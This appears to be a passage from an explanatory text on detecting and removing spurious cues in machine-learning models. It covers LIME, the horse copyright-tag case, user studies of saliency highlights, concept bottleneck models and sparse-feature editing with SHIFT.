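5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the probability from which patches are visible, using only a limited number of patches.
6. It highlights the patches that raise the probability in this formula.

In the fifth step, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over copies of e^(−D²/σ²) × (f − g)²

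Here f is the classifier's probability for a copy, g is the formula's prediction, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose a photo has only two patches, the snow and the animal, and the classifier responds like this:

| Snow visible | Animal visible | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 85% |
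| No | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 15% |

The formula 0.15 + 0.70 × snow + 0.05 × animal fits all four rows exactly. The snow counts fourteen times as much as the animal, so the user needs to see the snow highlighted.

The formula describes the classifier only for pictures similar to this one, and even for those it may fit badly if the patches interact in complicated ways. Highlighting patches also would not explain an answer that depends on the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls photos "retro" because of their overall sepia colour.

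### A copyright tag on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a spurious cue that nobody had planted. Using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos, they compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier that summarises small local patterns in the image. The two recognised horses almost equally well. Average precision, a score that combines missed horses and false alarms, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

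The researchers made highlights by dividing each classifier's score among the pixels. The network's highlights fell on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's fell on the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photos had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection came from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a watermark, and the competition's organisers and entrants had missed this for years.

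Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the highlights because they show directly that the tag changed the classifier's output. The usual accuracy test could not have exposed the problem, since the test photos had the same tags as the training photos.

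### Highlights shown to people with no suspicion

In both cases, the people interpreting the highlights had some advantage. The students had seen two revealing mistakes, and Lapuschkin's team were specialists with a second classifier for comparison. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a more ordinary situation in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers.

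One classifier had learned from photos in which each dog breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. Participants saw photos with the classifier's answers and highlights, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The highlights came from three methods based on how much a small change to each pixel would alter the classifier's score.

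| Highlighting method | Average rating of a sound classifier | Average rating of the background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, people rated the background classifier much lower than the sound one, though some still recommended it. With the third, they rated it slightly higher. For all three methods, most people said the highlights were not where they had expected, so they had noticed something odd but did not treat it as a reason to reject the classifier.

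They doubted a classifier trained on random labels much more, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. Anyone who knows dogs can see that such a classifier names the wrong breeds. The researchers showed people the background classifier's answers on photos with the backgrounds it had learned, so most of those answers would have been right. This may be why people doubted it less than the students doubted the wolf classifier.

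Everyone in that study saw highlights, so its results can't be used to measure how much the highlights helped. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included a group that saw only the model's answers. They also told some of the 200 participants which kinds of spurious cue to look for. About half the participants had trained a model before.

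Besides SmoothGrad highlights, the study tested two kinds of explanation. One scored how strongly the classifier's prediction of a breed depended on a concept the researchers chose, such as floppy ears. The other showed the training photos that most influenced an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the answers | Sound classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Faulty classifier, told |
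|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the concept scores led people to reject the faulty classifier, and only when people knew what to look for. That conclusion is fair, but perhaps slightly too negative about highlights. People who had not been warned rated the faulty classifier 3 with highlights and 4 without them, and rated the sound classifier 4 either way. The highlights seem to have raised some doubt, but a rating in the middle of the scale would not necessarily stop a sale.

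### Why confirming a cue is easier than finding one

The 2022 paper also tested the explanations without people. In one test, the researchers pasted a hospital's initials onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate developmental stage. They counted the model as relying on the initials if adding them to other X-rays changed the model's estimate to pre-puberty for more than 85% of those X-rays.

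When a picture contained the tag, the highlights marked it reasonably well. Their similarity to a perfect highlight was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. When the cue was a blurred background instead, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, so an expert could miss a cue like blur even when looking at a picture that contains it.

Most pictures an expert examines may not contain the cue. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four highlighting methods gave noticeably different results for the faulty model and a sound one, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues still count this as a failure to reveal the problem. An engineer who has only the faulty model has no sound one to compare it with, and she could not tell from the highlights alone that the cause is a tag.

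The highlights could also raise false alarms. When a good model was given a tagged X-ray, the highlights still partly marked the tag, although the tag had almost no effect on the model's answers. An engineer who relied on the highlights alone might reject such a model.

If she already suspects the tag, she can avoid both problems by pasting it onto a few X-rays and checking whether the answers change. Otherwise, she first has to come across a tagged picture. If a fifth of the photos have a tag, as with the horses, she has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one in ten photos picked at random. If only one photo in a hundred has it, the chance is about 10%, and she would need to look at about 230 photos to raise it to 90%. She then still has to notice the highlight and realise that it matters.

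Concept scores depend even more on the user already suspecting the right cue, because someone has to choose which concepts to test. For the hand X-rays, a natural list would include clinical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not reliably distinguish the faulty model from the sound one, and only a test of the tag itself did.

A program can sort the highlights into groups, so that an expert can look at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of photos. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for the horse photos and got four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photos, and tags in wide photos.

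The same method found a cue that the researchers had missed when they went through the network's highlights by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually made a strip of plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how they filled the gaps strongly affected the network's answers.

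This shows that experts can find a cue they did not suspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods do this. But people may not notice the cue even when they use a method that scores well, as the dog-breed testers showed. Automatic grouping can also miss cues. When Adebayo and colleagues tried a program that splits images into candidate concepts, it separated out the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for blur.

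### Deleting the cue

Once someone has found a spurious cue, the simplest repair is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a classifier that labeled online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It got 94% of test messages right, but partly by using words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

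The researchers asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning to look at LIME's explanations and mark words that should not count. The workers did this in three rounds, with retraining after each, and spent about 11 minutes in total on each classifier. They removed about 200 words on average, including 174 that at least half of the workers had chosen. The classifiers became better at sorting a separate set of websites that the workers had never seen.

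The websites were important because the original test would have favoured the bad classifier. The researchers compared it with a version they had cleaned themselves:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original messages | Accuracy on the websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The asthma edit also looked worse on ordinary test data. But Ribeiro's team could check their repair by collecting websites, which is much easier than finding pneumonia patients whom doctors had sent home at random.

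The tags in the horse photos would also be easy to delete because they are in a corner. Snow is harder to delete because it surrounds the animal, and replacing it with an artificial background could create a new spurious cue.

### Training on corrected explanations

Another option is to leave the snow in the photos and train the model not to use it. An expert marks the part of each photo that should not count, and training then adds a penalty for using it, just as it can for a word that a user rejects in explanatory debugging. One version of the total penalty for a photo is

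−log(probability of the right label) + λ × sum over marked pixels of (sensitivity to the pixel)²

A pixel's sensitivity is how much the model's score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and λ is again the weight given to the correction.

Suppose a simple model scores "wolf" as a × snow + b × muzzle, and in the training photos every wolf has both snow and a wolf's muzzle while huskies have neither. With a = 3 and b = 1, each wolf scores 4 and each husky 0. The scores are the same with a = 0 and b = 4, so both versions fit the labels equally well. If the expert marks the snow and λ is 0.1, the first version gets a penalty of 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 and the second gets none. Training will therefore make the model rely more on the muzzle.

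This works only if the photos contain something better to learn. If the muzzle is often hidden, the model will lose some accuracy on the training photos when it stops using the snow. The marks also need to cover the whole cue. If an expert marks the snow on the ground but misses the snow on the trees, the model can still use the snow on the trees. The method also requires someone to mark a lot of photos, and marking 20,000 takes a long time.

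In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues cite three studies that used penalties of this kind, and say that one of them, by Rieger and colleagues, helped models avoid spurious cues. But a highlight that avoids the spurious cue after training is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the training directly rewarded the model for producing such a highlight. They also point out that highlights are easy to manipulate. Testing the model on wolves without snow and huskies in snow would be safer.

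### Models that predict named concepts first

An expert who marks a region tells the model where not to look. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained models to look for things that experts already have names for. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts from the picture, then predicts the label from the concepts alone:

concepts = g(picture), label = f(concepts)

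For knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones, and the label was the severity of arthritis. For bird photos, the 112 attributes included wing colour and beak shape, and the label was one of 200 species.

Suppose f is simply 0.5 + 1.0 × bone spurs + 0.5 × narrowing. The model sees bone spurs of grade 2 and narrowing of grade 1, so it predicts a severity of 3. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is just a flaw in the image and sets it to zero. The prediction immediately falls to 1. (The model Koh and colleagues used for knees was a small neural network, but a correction has its effect in the same way.)

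A concept bottleneck model predicts the label using only its list of concepts, which could make it less accurate. Koh and colleagues compared a standard network with bottleneck models trained in three ways. They trained g, which predicts the concepts from the image, and f, which predicts the label from the concepts, either separately, with g first and then f on its output, or together. Training them together minimises the penalty for wrong labels plus λ times the penalty for wrong concepts.

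| Training | Typical error on knees, in grades | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| One after the other | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Together | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | Not applicable |

Using the concepts didn't reduce accuracy on the knee images, but it lowered accuracy on the bird images by 2 to 7 percentage points, presumably because some species differ in ways that the 112 attributes don't capture.

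### What happens when someone corrects a concept

Koh and colleagues report that correcting some of the model's concept mistakes made it substantially more accurate than the standard network. But they simulated the corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the recorded ones, as an expert who never made a mistake would. Corrections by real people would improve accuracy less, possibly much less.

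An error rate of 3.4% on 112 attributes means about four are wrong for each bird. Suppose a birdwatcher checks the whole list, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 10% of the correct values. She fixes about two attributes but introduces about eleven new errors. To improve the list at that detection rate, she would have to wrongly change less than about 2% of the correct values. A radiologist checking ten concepts has a more manageable job, especially if the screen shows which ones would change the diagnosis.

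The birdwatcher could make the model's prediction worse even with an accurate correction. The attribute records were unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the same values. If most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having black wings. Correcting the wing colour of an unusually pale crow would therefore give the model a combination of attributes that no crow had in its training data.

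Correcting a concept's score can also make the model's prediction wrong because of leakage, which means that the score carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose ravens and crows both have black wings, but a model trained on concepts and labels together learns to score black wings at 0.95 for ravens and 0.80 for crows. The difference comes from beak size, which isn't on the list of concepts, and the second part of the model can use the wing score to tell the two species apart. If a user looking at a crow raises "black wings" from 0.80 to 1, she is right about the wings, but the model may now classify the bird as a raven.

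Separate training avoids this problem because f learns from the recorded yes-or-no values, which can't contain such hints. This may partly explain why the separately trained model was less accurate on birds. A designer may therefore have to choose between a model that is more accurate on its own and one that responds more sensibly to corrections.

A model that uses named concepts can also rely on spurious cues. If most X-rays with bone spurs come from one hospital, the model could learn to report a bone spur whenever it sees that hospital's tag. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well on concepts for the wrong reasons if the test pictures share the same bias. A radiologist could correct the false spur for one patient, but the model would keep making the same mistake with other patients.

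Later versions take less work to label concepts, in some cases because a language model suggests them. It is less clear how best to use people's corrections. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the field still lacked a principled way to correct concepts while a model is in use.

### Removing a cue from a language model

Designers have to choose the concepts for a bottleneck model before they train it. For language models that are already trained, researchers have tried to find similar concepts inside the model. Marks and colleagues introduced one such method, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024).

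A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so people can't easily tell what it is for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise, such as feminine pronouns. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that human evaluators found such features far easier to interpret than the raw numbers.

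The review gives the example of a model that decides whether a text describes a doctor or a nurse, and relies partly on the person's gender. To find out which features matter, researchers measure how much the output changes when they change a feature. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) gives the formula for this indirect effect:

indirect effect = output with the feature set to a new value − original output

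Suppose the output is the log-odds of "nurse" over "doctor", and for some text it is 2.0, a probability of 88%. Setting the feature for feminine pronouns to zero lowers the log-odds to 0.5, or 62%. The indirect effect is −1.5, so the pronouns were pushing the model strongly towards "nurse".

Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so researchers usually estimate their effects from the slope of the output. If a feature's value is 3 and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit, setting the feature to zero should change the output by −1.5. The estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change in a straight line, so it makes sense to test the most important features directly.

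A person then looks at the features with large effects, decides which ones should not matter and switches them off. This helps with unknown cues, because these features may include some that nobody thought to test. But the person still has to recognise which features are bad. That is easy for feminine pronouns, because gender bias is a familiar problem, but it would be harder for a cue like the aeroplane padding.

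*Sparse Feature Circuits* found SHIFT significantly more effective than switching off individual neurons, even though the neuron method had what the researchers call an unfair advantage. This is good evidence that the features are better units to edit than neurons, but much weaker evidence that SHIFT is the best way to remove a cue, because neurons are a poor starting point for this kind of editing. For a known cue like gender, a harder test would be to compare SHIFT with replacing "he" and "she" with a neutral word in the training texts and retraining the classifier, which requires no sparse autoencoder.

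SHIFT would have a clearer advantage where the cue is hard to find in the text, or where retraining is too expensive. Like simply replacing pronouns, switching off the pronoun feature may leave much of the bias in place, because first names and words like "mother" also indicate gender. Deleting asthma from the pneumonia records would have had the same problem, because wheezing would still have indicated it. Switching off every feature related to gender might remove more of the bias, but could also make the model worse at working out who "she" refers to in a text about two people.

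The 2026 review also describes an automated process that finds narrow patterns of behaviour in large collections of text and maps the features behind them. This saves people from choosing examples by hand, but they still have to decide which features are legitimate. Whichever method they use, they can check the result by swapping "he" and "she" in new texts and counting how often the answer changes, much as Lapuschkin's team moved the copyright tag from a photo of a horse to one of a car.
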